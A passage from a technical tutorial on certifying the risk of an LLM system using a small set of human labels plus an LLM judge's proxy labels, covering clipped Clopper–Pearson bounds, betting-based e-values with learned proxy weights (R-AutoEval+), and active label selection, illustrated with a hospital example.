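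### Exact bounds for binary losses

When losses are binary, splitting also lets us use the Clopper–Pearson bound on the expected proxy loss, because the number of answers the judge flags has a binomial distribution. The bound doesn't apply to the bias, because L − L̃ can be −1, 0 or 1.

Einbinder and colleagues solve this by clipping. They replace L − L̃ by its positive part, (L − L̃)₊, which is 1 if the judge passes a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. False alarms, which would have counted as −1, now count as 0. The number of missed errors in the labelled sample then has a binomial distribution too. For every answer, L is at most L̃ + (L − L̃)₊, so

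R ≤ E[L̃] + E[(L − L̃)₊].

The hospital can compute its upper bound in four steps.

1. Choose δ₁ and δ₂ before looking at the losses.
2. Count the answers the judge flags among the N proxy-only items, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ₁.
3. Count the errors the judge missed among the n labelled items, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound at level δ₂.
4. Add the two bounds, and certify the threshold if the sum is at most α.

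Most statistical software can compute these bounds. For x events in n items, the upper bound at level δ is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. *RubricWorld* (2026) gives this formula and uses the bounds to decide whether to accept changes to a grading rubric for LLM graders.

In a different setting, *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) similarly discards information to get exact bounds, by converting continuous scores to binary ones. Its Clopper–Pearson intervals were significantly tighter than Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals at low and high cut-offs.

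### A worked example

Suppose that at some threshold the judge flags 500 of the 10,000 answers that only it has labelled. The pharmacist finds six wrong answers in the sample of 100. The judge flagged five of these and none of the 94 correct answers. The hospital uses α = 0.1, δ₁ = 0.01 and δ₂ = 0.09.

| Quantity | Observed | Level | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected proxy loss | 500 of 10,000 | 0.01 | 5.53% |
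| Missed errors | 1 of 100 | 0.09 | 3.96% |
| Risk (sum of the two) | | 0.10 | 9.49% |
| Risk from the human labels alone | 6 of 100 | 0.10 | 10.3% |

The sum is below 10%, so the hospital can certify the threshold, which it could not do with the pharmacist's labels alone. The judge helps because it catches most of the errors in a very large sample, where sampling error is small. The hospital then needs the pharmacist's labels only to show that the judge misses few errors.

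The general procedure usually fails on the same data. If every block average is exactly 0.05, each of the 99 answers on which the judge and the pharmacist agree multiplies the wealth by 1.026 at the largest allowed bet, and the missed error halves it. The final wealth is about 6.5, below the required 10. The wealth reaches 10 earlier only if the missed error comes after the 89th label.

The result also depends on how the hospital splits δ. Einbinder and colleagues recommend making δ₁ much smaller than δ₂, because a stricter level raises the bound only slightly when the sample is large. If the hospital had used 0.05 for each, the two bounds would have been 5.37% and 4.66%, which sum to 10.03%, and the threshold would have failed. The hospital can't try several splits and keep the one that passes, since that would give it several chances to certify an unsafe threshold.

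The result of one example could be due to luck, so we compare the procedures over repeated samples. Suppose the true rates match the example: the proxy risk is 5%, missed errors occur in 1% of all answers, and there are no false alarms, so the true risk is 6%. The clipped procedure then certifies the threshold in about 73% of samples, compared with 44% when using the pharmacist's labels alone. It nearly always certifies the threshold when a sample contains at most one missed error, but fails to when there are two, which typically give a total bound of 10.9%.

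Even a perfect judge can't remove the need for human labels. At the proxy risk in the example, the hospital needs at least 53 labels to certify the threshold, and 53 are enough only if none of them reveals an error the judge missed. If the judge flags nothing and N is extremely large, the minimum is 23. Without the judge, 22 of the pharmacist's labels are enough if they show no errors, so the judge is useful only at thresholds where there are errors for it to catch.

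### When clipping is too strict

Clipping ignores false alarms, so it can make the bound too high. For binary losses, the two expected values that the procedure bounds add up to

E[L̃] + E[(L − L̃)₊] = R + P(L = 0, L̃ = 1).

The last term is the share of all answers that the judge flags even though they are correct. The procedure therefore limits the share of answers that the judge flags or the pharmacist would call wrong. This share equals the true risk only if the judge never flags a correct answer.

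In some applications, false alarms are impossible. Einbinder and colleagues give an example from image classification, where the system outputs a set of possible labels and the loss is 1 if the set leaves out the true one. They use the classifier's top guess as the proxy label. Any set that contains the true label also contains the top guess, so the proxy loss can't be 1 when the true loss is 0.

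A judge of free-text answers will usually raise some false alarms. Suppose the pharmacist finds two in the sample of 100, and the other numbers in the worked example stay the same. The PPI estimate falls from 6% to 4% because some of the judge's flags now appear to be wrong, but the clipped bound stays at 9.49%.

More labels don't remove this excess. The judge from the earlier example reports the true loss 90% of the time and the opposite loss otherwise. At a true risk of 5%, it wrongly flags 9.5% of all answers. The clipped procedure therefore compares 14.5% with the 10% limit and will almost never certify the threshold, no matter how many answers the pharmacist checks. The general procedure can certify it with enough labels, because the corrected losses have mean R.

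With clipping, a harsh judge can also be much less useful than a lenient one with the same agreement rate, even though the harsh judge gave a larger effective sample size at the best proxy weight. Suppose the true risk is 6% and the judge catches every error but also wrongly flags 2% of all answers. Its proxy risk is 8%, and the total bound is typically about 11% even though the labelled sample contains no missed errors. With the lenient judge in the worked example, the procedure usually certifies the same threshold. A hospital that plans to use the clipped procedure should therefore tell its judge, before calibration begins, to flag only clear errors.

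Einbinder and colleagues point out that clipping also reduces variance, which can make up for some of the bias. If the judge misses errors in 1% of answers and raises false alarms in 2%, clipping reduces the standard deviation of the rectifier from 0.017 to 0.010 with 100 labels. Under the normal approximation at δ₂ = 0.09, this shrinks the margin by about one percentage point, but clipping also adds a bias of two percentage points. In this case, clipping is useful mainly because it allows an exact bound with few labels.

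In their experiments, the clipped procedure was more powerful with a few hundred labels or fewer, and the general one was tighter with a few thousand. They suggest looking for a direct bound on the mean of a variable with three possible values, which would make clipping unnecessary.

### Why the search works for any risk curve

Some risks, such as the error rate among answered questions, can both rise and fall as the threshold is loosened. A few confident mistakes could make the error rate 12% at the strictest threshold, while many correct answers could bring it down to 6% at a more lenient one.

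Einbinder and colleagues prove that the ordered search is valid for such risks by showing that it makes the same decisions as the hypothesis tests in *Learn then Test*. At each threshold, the test computes a p-value, the lowest error level at which it would reject the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α.

A test and an upper bound use the same calculation, so they certify the same thresholds. The p-value for the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α is at most δ exactly when the upper bound at level δ is at most α. For example, with α = 10% and δ = 0.1, five errors in 100 labels give a Clopper–Pearson bound of 9.1% and a p-value of 0.058, so both methods certify the threshold. Six errors give a bound of 10.3% and a p-value of 0.117, so neither does.

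*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to LLM judges that can decline to give a verdict, and uses this link in a short proof that the bound is valid. If the true risk is above the bound, then the probability, under the true risk, of seeing no more errors than were observed is below δ. Error counts that low occur with probability at most δ, so the bound fails with probability at most δ.

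The rest of the proof is the earlier argument about the first unsafe threshold on the list. The calibration data don't affect which threshold that is, so a single valid bound there is enough. The risk can rise and fall any number of times along the list, because the proof doesn't require later thresholds to be unsafe. The bounds at different thresholds can also be dependent, so the hospital can use the same pharmacist's labels and the same judge's verdicts throughout the search.

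The order still matters for power, because a search that starts at the threshold with a 12% error rate will usually stop at once. The hospital needs separate data to choose a better order. In an experiment on film reviews, Einbinder and colleagues used half of the calibration labels to choose the candidates and the other half to test them.

To control the error rate among answered questions, the hospital has to restrict both samples to questions the system answers at the threshold it is testing. It then forms blocks or counts missed errors within these smaller samples. With the clipped procedure, a threshold that leaves only 20 labelled questions fails however accurate the judge is, because the bound on missed errors is then at least 11.3% at δ₂ = 0.09.

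### What the guarantee assumes

With either bound, the ordered search satisfies P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, where the probability is over the random draw of both the labelled and the proxy-only data. A poor judge can make the hospital reject safe thresholds, but the probability of certifying an unsafe one remains at most δ.

The labelled, proxy-only and future questions must still be independent draws from the same distribution. If the hospital collects ten near-identical questions from each clinician, it has less information than it would from the same number of independent questions, and the bounds may be too low.

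The judge must be fixed before calibration. If the provider updates the model after it labels the 100 answers but before it labels the other 10,000, the expected proxy losses may differ between the two sets and no longer cancel. The judge should also grade each answer separately, because its verdicts may not be independent if it compares answers within a batch.

Cross-fitting keeps the estimate unbiased, but it makes the corrected losses depend on one another, so the finite-sample bounds don't apply directly. A hospital that wants to fine-tune its judge and keep the guarantee should instead split its labels, using some for fine-tuning and the rest for calibration.

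The hospital must also choose the proxy weight without looking at the calibration losses. Einbinder and colleagues use w = 1 by default in their finite-sample procedures.

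## Learning how far to trust the proxy during the test

Setting w = 1 works well only with a good judge, and can be worse than using no judge if the judge is poor. The hospital can learn the best weight only from the pharmacist's labels, which it also needs for the test.

Using the same labels to choose the weight and compute the bound breaks the guarantee. If the hospital computed an upper bound at eleven weights and kept the lowest, it would have eleven chances of getting a bound that is too low. Einbinder and colleagues therefore held that tuning the weight while keeping a finite-sample guarantee requires extra held-out data. They tried this on image classification, using 200 of 2,000 labels to estimate the weight and the rest to compute the bound. The tuned weight helped when the proxy labels were inaccurate. When they were accurate, the best weight was already close to 1, and giving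 up 200 labels made the bound slightly worse.

A hospital with 100 labels could spare perhaps ten. If 5% of answers contain errors, there is about a 60% chance that a sample of ten would contain none, and the hospital would then learn nothing about whether the judge catches errors.

*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) avoids the split with a method called R-AutoEval+. It goes through the labels one at a time, testing each with proxy weights learned from earlier labels and then using it to update the weights. Betting tests already choose the size of each bet from past data. For example, *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) uses such bets to keep the risk below its limit at all times as labels arrive. R-AutoEval+ applies the same principle to the proxy weight.

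### A separate bet for each weight

Before the test, the hospital lists several candidate weights from 0 to 1 and divides one unit of money among them. Park and colleagues use ten evenly spaced weights with equal shares in their main experiments. The hospital also pairs each labelled answer with its own block of proxy-only answers, as in the general procedure of Einbinder and colleagues. For each labelled answer in turn, it does the following:

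1. For each candidate weight w, compute the corrected loss W(w) = w × (average proxy loss in the block) + L − wL̃.
2. Compute the factor 1 − b(W(w) − α) for each weight, using a bet b chosen from earlier items only. Multiply that weight's own running wealth, E(w), by this factor.
3. Average the factors using the current shares, and multiply the total wealth by the result.
4. Update the shares. Each weight's new share is proportional to its starting share times E(w).
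5. Certify the threshold if the total wealth has reached 1/δ. Otherwise, move on to the next labelled answer.

The corrected loss lies between −w and 1 + w, so the bet must stay below 1/(1 + w − α), a limit that falls as the weight w rises.

The table shows the factors for three weights, assuming that α = 0.1, every bet is 0.4, and the judge flags 5% of the answers in the block.

| Labelled answer | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
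|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the judge passes it | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Wrong, and the judge flags it | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Wrong, but the judge passes it | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Correct, but the judge flags it | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.42 |

A high weight gives up a little wealth on each ordinary correct answer and avoids a large loss whenever the judge catches an error. A judge that raises many false alarms, which seem to bring large gains in the last row, also flags more answers in the blocks. If it flags 18% of each block, an ordinary correct answer multiplies the wealth at full weight by only 0.968, so the bet loses money on the most common kind of answer.

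In the earlier worked example, the pharmacist found six wrong answers among 100, and the judge caught five of them with no false alarms. With the factors in the table, the wealth after 100 labels is about 2.7 at w = 0, 4.0 at w = 0.5 and 4.4 at w = 1. The shares, which started at a third each, are now roughly 25%, 36% and 40%, so the weights are still barely distinguished. The total wealth is 3.7, well short of the required 10. If labels kept coming in the same proportions, the total would reach 10 after about 174 labels. Using only w = 1 would take about 155 labels, and using only w = 0, which relies on the pharmacist's labels alone, would take about 228.

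### Why learning the weight keeps the guarantee

Suppose the threshold is unsafe, so that R exceeds α. When the next labelled answer arrives, the earlier items have already determined the shares and bets. Since every corrected loss has mean R, the expected factor for total wealth is

∑ s(w) [1 − b(w)(R − α)],

where s(w) is the current share of weight w and the sum runs over all candidate weights. The shares add up to 1 and no term in brackets exceeds 1, so the expected factor is at most 1. This holds at every step, which means that the expected total wealth never rises above its starting value of 1. Total wealth is therefore an e-value, which is all the test needs.

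The proof does not require the hospital to choose its shares or bets well. If the hospital put all its money on the worst weight, it would waste labels, but its probability of certifying an unsafe threshold would still be at most δ. As in other betting tests, the hospital can stop labelling as soon as the total reaches 1/δ.

The shares can also be left out of the calculation. Park and colleagues show that when the factors are multiplied together, each round's denominator cancels the previous round's numerator, and the total wealth becomes

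E = ∑ s₀(w) E(w),

where s₀(w) is the starting share. R-AutoEval+ therefore gives the same result as dividing the money among the candidate weights at the start and never moving any of it. The shares change because some weights earn more than others. With equal starting shares, the hospital can run ten ordinary betting tests side by side and average their e-values, which is valid because an average of e-values is itself an e-value.

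At an unsafe threshold, averaging the ten e-values keeps the expected value at or below 1, whereas keeping only the largest can raise it well above 1. Because the hospital doesn't know the best weight in advance, it bets part of its money on the others and ends up with less than if it had bet everything on the best one.

### How many labels the test needs

As before, certifying a safe threshold takes roughly ln(1/δ)/g labels when δ is small, where g is now the largest expected growth in log wealth per label that a constant bet can achieve at a given proxy weight. *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of betting tests, no betting rule can use fewer labels than this on average, and that some rules come arbitrarily close to this number, in relative terms, as δ approaches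 zero. For such a rule, the shortfall in log wealth relative to the best constant bet must grow more slowly than the number of labels.

The universal portfolio, a rule from investment theory, qualifies. It averages all possible bet sizes, weighting each by how much money a bettor would have made so far by always using it. R-AutoEval+ applies the same method to proxy weights. In one version, the log wealth is never more than ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 below that of the best constant bet.

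Park and colleagues extended the result to the mixture of weights. Total wealth is at least s₀(w)E(w) for every w, so its logarithm is at most ln(1/s₀(w)) below the log wealth of any single weight. With ten equal shares, this gap is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, no matter how many labels the hospital collects. As δ approaches zero, the required log wealth grows without limit and the gap becomes negligible by comparison. In that limit, R-AutoEval+ needs no more labels than the best weight on the list. Because the list includes 0 and 1, it does at least as well as both the human labels alone and the full-weight test of Einbinder and colleagues.

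A simple approximation shows what determines g. For small y, ln(1 − y) is close to −y − y²/2, so the expected growth at bet b is about

b(α − R) − (b²/2) [Var(W) + (α − R)²].

Choosing b to maximise this expression gives

1/g ≈ 2 [1 + Var(W)/(α − R)²].

The number of labels needed therefore depends on the variance of the corrected loss relative to how far the risk is below the limit. When the variance term dominates, halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, while halving the variance halves that number. At a given threshold, R and α are the same for every proxy weight, so under this approximation the weight that gives the lowest variance needs the fewest labels.

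For example, suppose R = 0.1, α = 0.12 and δ = 0.1, and the hospital has ten proxy-only answers for each label. The approximation gives about 1,040 labels without a judge. With the judge that is right 90% of the time, the approximation gives about 1,250 at full weight and 670 at the best weight.

The approximation is too optimistic when the risk is far below the limit. For human labels with R = 0.05 and α = 0.1, it gives 92 labels, while the exact growth rate gives about 140. It also ignores the limit on bet size, which matters most for very good judges.

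### Where the efficiency result stops

Farzaneh and Simeone conclude that R-AutoEval+ is guaranteed to do at least as well as testing with human labels alone, but the theorem proves this only as δ approaches zero. Park and colleagues list this restriction among the limitations of their method. A hospital that uses δ = 0.1 is far from that limit. Its test needs a log wealth of 2.3, which is also the most it can lose by splitting its starting money equally over ten weights. In the worst case, the best weight therefore has to turn one unit into 100 instead of 10, which takes about twice as many labels. At δ = 0.000001, the same loss increases the number of labels needed by only about 17%.

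The actual loss is usually smaller, because weights close to the best one also perform well. But R-AutoEval+ can need more human labels than a test that uses human labels alone. In the earlier example of a strict threshold with no errors and no flags, the test with human labels alone needed 22 and the full-weight test needed 45. A mixture of ten equally spaced weights, also with the largest allowed bets, needs 30, so it avoids most of the extra labels that full weight needs because its bets are smaller.

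Having to learn the bets also reduces the wealth. For the version of the universal portfolio described above, the worst-case bound on the loss in log wealth is about 3.0 after 100 labels, more than the 2.3 that the test requires. Park and colleagues also tried the simpler betting rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which Einbinder and colleagues use. That rule sets the bet from the variance of past corrected losses. It takes much less computing and performed very well in their experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and the shares concentrated less around the best weight.

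Park and colleagues also list as a limitation that the hospital has to fix the candidate weights in advance. This does little harm if the best weight lies between 0 and 1. With ten evenly spaced candidates, the nearest one is at most 0.056 away, which raises the variance by no more than about 2% for the judges in their simulation. A longer list would mostly split the money among more candidates. However, the list excludes negative weights and weights above 1, so the test can't make full use of a judge whose verdicts tend to be the reverse of the pharmacist's, or whose losses are too small in scale.

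The method also needs real unlabelled inputs. The hospital can let a model grade the 10,000 extra answers, but the questions must come from clinicians. If another LLM wrote them, the judge's expected loss on those questions could differ from its expected loss on the labelled sample, and the corrected losses would no longer have mean R. This would undermine both the guarantee and the efficiency result.

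### A simulation with judges of known accuracy

Park and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the shares move towards sensible weights. The true risk was 0.1, the limit was 0.12, and there were ten proxy-only items per label. The judge flipped the true loss at random, as in the earlier examples. They used 100 evenly spaced candidate weights and gave each an equal starting share.

The table compares the weights around which the shares concentrated with those that minimise the variance of the corrected loss.

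| Judge's accuracy | Shares concentrate near | Lowest variance, ten proxy items per label | Lowest variance, unlimited proxy items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

For the two better judges, the shares ended close to the predicted weights, though slightly above the prediction for ten proxy items. Such small differences have little effect on the number of labels. For the 99% judge, the best achievable growth is about 0.0089 per label at a weight of 0.8 and 0.0086 at 0.9, compared with 0.0020 without a judge. At these rates and δ = 0.1, the 99% judge would reduce the number of labels from about 1,150 to about 260.

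The two differ for the 70% judge. Its verdicts contain a little information, so a weight of about 0.15 should do slightly better than 0. But the gain in growth is only about 0.00014 per label, or 7%. At that rate, the share at 0.15 needs more than 7,000 labels to grow by a factor of 2.7 relative to the share at 0, and chance differences between samples are much larger than this for most of that time. The test therefore finds that the judge is nearly useless, but it can't determine the exact weight from a realistic number of labels. This matters little, because the test needs almost the same number of labels with either weight.

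In a second version with ten candidate weights, the number of labels needed, averaged over 100 runs, rose in proportion to ln(1/δ), as the theorem predicts. Park and colleagues report that R-AutoEval+ needed fewer labels than either the test using human labels alone or the full-weight test. They also turned the tests into two-sided 99.9% confidence intervals for the risk, and R-AutoEval+ gave the narrowest intervals for all three judges.

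The simulated judges make mistakes at random, and the risk stays the same throughout. The simulation is a good check that the algorithm works as intended, but the gains depend on the accuracy figures that Park and colleagues chose. They also used the method with actual LLM judges to choose among compressed language models and among prompts.

### Testing many settings

So far, the hospital has tested one threshold. Farzaneh and Simeone explain how to use R-AutoEval+ with a list of candidate settings. The hospital runs the algorithm separately for each setting and passes the e-values to a multiple-testing procedure. Each setting has its own shares, which is useful because the judge may be reliable on the answers that one threshold lets through but unreliable on those let through by another.

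For thresholds, the ordered search still works, and the same pharmacist's labels serve every test.

When settings have no natural order, as may be the case with prompts, the hospital can apply the Bonferroni correction, which raises the required wealth from 1/δ to K/δ for K candidates. A less strict alternative in the monograph controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsafe settings among those certified. This certifies more candidates, but it doesn't guarantee that the one setting the hospital deploys is safe with probability 1 − δ. The hospital will probably want the most lenient certified setting, which may well be unsafe.

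Different prompts also produce different answers, so each may need its own labels. For such cases, Farzaneh and Simeone describe a sequential procedure that uses most of its evaluations on the uncertified candidate with the highest wealth and the rest on randomly chosen ones. In a test with 20 settings of a wireless scheduler, which decides when to send data packets, they compared this procedure with random selection limited to 2,000 evaluations. Choosing by wealth 75% of the time reached half of random selection's final detection rate after about 150 evaluations when controlling the false discovery rate, and after about 335 with the Bonferroni correction. The test used only true losses, and they suggest combining the procedure with proxy labels as future work.

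Farzaneh and Simeone's example for R-AutoEval+ uses the same kind of scheduler. The loss is 1 if the average packet delay in a simulated episode exceeds 10 milliseconds, and the risk limit is 0.3. Of the 20 candidate settings, 16 are safe. They used proxy weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with equal starting shares. To certify a setting, they required a wealth of 200, the Bonferroni threshold for δ = 0.1.

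With 80 true losses per setting, testing without a proxy certified 59% of the safe settings on average, while the full-weight test certified 94%. The full-weight test certified nearly all of them with 400 true losses, but testing without a proxy still missed more than a fifth with 2,000. R-AutoEval+ caught up with the full-weight test after fewer than 50 losses. No method certified an unsafe setting in any of the 300 runs.

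This example uses the artificial proxy described earlier, which is unusually favourable and allows larger bets than a hospital could safely place with an LLM judge. The proxy is a shrunken and shifted copy of the true loss, so the two are perfectly correlated for any one setting. The shrinkage is only 10%, so giving the proxy full weight removes 99% of the variance. Farzaneh and Simeone also replaced the block averages with the proxy's exact mean over all episodes, which removes the noise from the proxy-only data. The example supports the claim that R-AutoEval+ quickly finds and uses a very good proxy, but it does not show how many labels a real judge would save.

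## Choosing which outputs people label

If the pharmacist checks a random sample, most of the answers checked will be ones the judge has already graded correctly. In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès proposed prioritizing the items where the model is least certain. If the judge is nearly always right about common drugs and often wrong about rare ones, the pharmacist should check a larger share of the answers about rare drugs. A plain average would then give rare drugs too much influence, so the hospital has to weight each label by the inverse of its answer's chance of being selected.

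### Weighting each label by its chance of being drawn

For each answer, the hospital sets a labelling probability π(x). This may depend on anything it can see without the pharmacist, such as the question, the confidence score and the judge's verdict. It then flips a coin ξ that equals 1 with probability π(x), and the pharmacist checks the answer if ξ = 1. The corrected loss is

V = L̃ + ξ (L − L̃)/π(x).

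If nobody checks the answer, V is the proxy loss. If the pharmacist checks it and finds an error that the judge missed, V is 1/π(x). At a labelling probability of 2%, one such error counts as 50, because it stands for all the similar errors that nobody checked.

V is unbiased. For a fixed answer, only the coin is random. The second term equals (L − L̃)/π(x) with probability π(x) and zero otherwise, so its expected value is L − L̃ and the expected value of V is L. Averaging over answers gives E[V] = R. This holds for any judge and any choice of probabilities, as long as every answer the judge might get wrong has some chance of selection. The coin must also not depend on the true loss except through π(x). For example, mistakes that clinicians volunteer can't count as draws, because clinicians report an answer only when they think it is wrong.

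The coin also determines the variance. For a fixed answer, V has mean L and variance (L − L̃)²(1 − π(x))/π(x). Adding the variance of L itself gives

Var(V) = Var(L) + E[(L − L̃)² (1/π(x) − 1)].

The first term would remain even if the pharmacist checked every answer. The second comes from leaving answers unchecked, and it is large where the judge is often wrong and the pharmacist checks few answers.

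Suppose the hospital can afford to label a share B of all answers on average. Let m(x) be the typical size of the judge's error on answers that look like x, measured as a root mean square, so that m(x)² = E[(L − L̃)² | x]. The hospital then has to minimise E[m²/π] subject to E[π] = B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(E[m])² = (E[(m/√π) × √π])² ≤ E[m²/π] × B.

So E[m²/π] can't be lower than (E[m])²/B, and it reaches this value when

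π(x) = B m(x)/E[m].

The best labelling probability is therefore proportional to the expected size of the proxy's error, provided that the formula never gives a probability above 1. With binary losses, m(x) is the square root of the judge's error rate, so if the judge is wrong sixteen times as often about some answers, the pharmacist should check those four times as often. If the proxy loss is an accurate probability p that the answer is wrong, m(x) is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = ½, where the outcome is most uncertain.

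### An example with two groups of answers

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 answers and a budget of 100 labels, so B is 1%. Nine tenths of the questions are routine, and the judge is wrong on 0.25% of the answers to those. The rest concern rare drugs, and the judge is wrong on 16% of those answers. Overall, the judge is wrong on about 1.8% of answers.

The typical error m is √0.0025 = 0.05 for routine questions and √0.16 = 0.4 for questions about rare drugs, and it averages 0.085 across all 10,000 questions. The formula gives a labelling probability of 0.59% for routine answers and 4.7% for rare-drug answers. The pharmacist then checks about 53 of the 9,000 routine answers and 47 of the 1,000 rare-drug answers, instead of 90 and 10.

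E[m²/π] is 0.01825/0.01 = 1.825 with uniform labelling and 0.085²/0.01 = 0.7225 with targeted labelling. If the true risk is 6%, targeting reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 1.4 to 0.9 percentage points. The pharmacist would have to check about 253 answers to get the same precision from uniform labelling.

The gain from targeting depends on how much the judge's error rate differs between groups that the hospital can recognise in advance. If the judge were wrong about 1% of routine answers and 4% of the others, the best targeting would help only as much as having 7% more labels.

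### Certifying thresholds as answers arrive

*Active Statistical Inference* gives confidence intervals that are valid in large samples. In *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro combined the weighted correction with betting to get a finite-sample guarantee for risk control. Their method also lets the hospital start without calibration data and learn the threshold from the answers it handles in practice.

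The hospital begins at the strictest threshold, where the system answers nothing. For each new question it does the following:

1. Compute π(x) from the question and from earlier data only, and flip the coin.
2. If the coin selects the answer, ask the pharmacist to check it.
3. For each candidate threshold, compute V and multiply that threshold's wealth by 1 − b(V − α).
4. Deploy the most lenient threshold for which it and every stricter candidate have a wealth of at least 1/δ.

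One label updates the wealth at every threshold. The resulting guarantee covers the whole stream at once:

P(R(λ̂ₜ) ≤ α at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The hospital can therefore look at the results after every answer, loosen the threshold whenever the evidence allows, and stop at any time.

The method assumes that risk never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, and that it is zero at the strictest setting. The hospital can therefore start safely at that setting before it has any labels. The assumptions also imply that a single boundary separates safe thresholds from unsafe ones, and the search looks for that boundary. As in the ordered search, the procedure can deploy an unsafe threshold only if it certifies the first unsafe candidate, and Ville's inequality limits the probability that this ever happens to at most δ.

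Xu and colleagues look for the labelling policy that makes the wealth grow fastest at a given budget. They can't solve this exactly, so they maximise a quadratic lower bound on the expected growth, which holds for bets up to half of the permitted maximum. The bound depends on the policy only through the variance of V, so the best π is again proportional to the root-mean-square proxy error. The best proxy is the expected loss given everything the hospital can see. These quantities differ between thresholds, so they choose the policy for the last certified threshold, where the next decision will fall.

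The hospital doesn't know the ideal policy or proxy and has to estimate them. A regret theorem limits the cost. Compared with the ideal choices, the total loss in the growth bound is at most the sum of three parts:

- the loss from imperfect bets, which standard online-learning algorithms keep small relative to the number of answers
- a constant times the summed absolute errors in the labelling probabilities
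- a constant times the summed squared errors of the proxy.

If the estimates converge to the ideal ones, the average loss per answer goes to zero. But the theorem requires both the actual and the ideal labelling probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum, and its constants grow as that minimum shrinks. Xu and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation.

The experiments used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a labelling budget of 30%. In the simulation, a system accepts an item if its score is at least λ, and an accepted item with score s is wrong with probability 1 − s. This matches the hospital's problem of deciding which answers to show. Each of the 100 trials ran until it had 2,500 labels. Two policies chose what to label using model estimates of the loss and its spread, one with estimates from a pretrained model and the other with estimates it kept updating. Both reached more lenient thresholds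 on average than labelling everything or labelling a random 30%, whatever the number of labels. On ImageNet, with 1,000 image classes and 3,000 labels per trial, these two policies again did best and performed almost identically. All four policies kept the rate of safety violations below 5%.

Much of the advantage in the simulation comes from not labelling items that the system rejects. At the lowest safe threshold, about 0.55, the system rejects 55% of items, and their loss is zero whether or not anyone checks them. With an ideal proxy, the variance formula implies that the best policy needs about 61% fewer labels than labelling everything. Randomly labelling only accepted items would already reduce the number by about 59%. A hospital could get most of this benefit by not asking the pharmacist about answers that the system would withhold. It would still need to check some answers just below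 the current threshold, because their losses count at the next candidate threshold.

### Correcting the e-value itself

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply the same correction one step later. Many e-values are products of factors e(L), one for each item. Their method replaces each factor by

e(L̃) + ξ [e(L) − e(L̃)]/π(x).

Given the past data, the new factor has the same expected value as the original, so the product is still an e-value. The proxy and the labelling policy can change after every label, as long as they depend only on earlier data.

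For the bets in risk control, the factor e(L) = 1 − b(L − α) changes linearly with L, so the corrected factor is 1 − b(V − α), the same as in Xu and colleagues' method. The general version also covers e-values with other factors, including those used to test whether two variables are independent given a third.

Every factor must be non-negative, and this limits how few labels the hospital can use. If the original factors lie between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the labelling probability must be at least 1 − l/u. For the risk-control bet, this means

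π(x) ≥ b/(1 + bα).

At α = 0.1, the largest ordinary bet, 1.11, would require labelling every answer, and a bet of 0.5 would require labelling at least 48% of them. To label only 1%, the hospital has to reduce its bet to about 0.01. Csillag and colleagues therefore shrink the bets to fit the labelling budget.

Smaller bets make the wealth grow more slowly per answer. Suppose there are no errors or flags, and the hospital labels each answer with probability 1%. Even at the largest permitted bet, each answer multiplies the wealth by only 1.001, so it takes about 2,300 answers to reach a wealth of 10. The pharmacist checks about 23 of them, roughly the same as the 22 labels that would be enough without a judge. At that bet, the wealth also drops to zero if the pharmacist finds a single error that the judge missed. At half that bet, such an error halves the wealth, and the hospital needs about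 1,400 more answers without errors to recover.

Csillag and colleagues prove that as the proxy's predictions approach the truth, the expected growth of the corrected e-value approaches that of a fully labelled e-value that uses the same reduced bets. This guarantee doesn't cover the growth lost by making the bets smaller.

Their case studies cover several tasks.

| Task | Share labelled | Using labels alone | Corrected e-value |
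|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating diabetes prevalence from survey answers | 1% | Valid but wider interval | Narrower valid interval |
| Detecting a rise in a forest-cover model's error rate | 0.5% | Much slower detection | Much faster detection |
| Finding causal links among six variables | 10% | No links found | Over half of the links found, as many as with all data |

In the diabetes study, simply filling in the missing labels with predictions gave an interval that excluded the true prevalence. The corrected e-value gave a tighter interval than the original PPI method, which had to reserve some labels for training its model. In the forest-cover study, choosing labels actively led to only slightly earlier detection than labelling with a constant probability, and it used slightly more labels. Most of the improvement in that study came from the proxy.

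Csillag and colleagues say their method often cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They compare the number of labels with the length of the stream, so labelling 1% of the stream always counts as a 100-fold cut. In the example without errors, the hospital also labels one answer in a hundred, but it saves no labels compared with using 22 ordinary labels.

### Picking the next answer from a pool

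When answers arrive in a stream, the hospital has to decide whether to label each one as it arrives. If all the answers are available at the start, it can compare them and choose the most useful one to label next. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models. The proxy provides the losses L̃ for the correction, and a second model, the surrogate, predicts which answers are worth labelling.

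In a pool of T answers, the method draws n without replacement. If it draws the i-th answer with probability q from those that remain, the answer gets the weight

v = 1 + [(T − n)/(T − i)] × [1/((T − i + 1)q) − 1].

An answer drawn with the same probability as all the others gets a weight of 1, and one that was less likely to be drawn gets more. The estimate is

R̂ = (1/n) ∑ vᵢ [Lᵢ − w(L̃ᵢ − average L̃ in the pool)].

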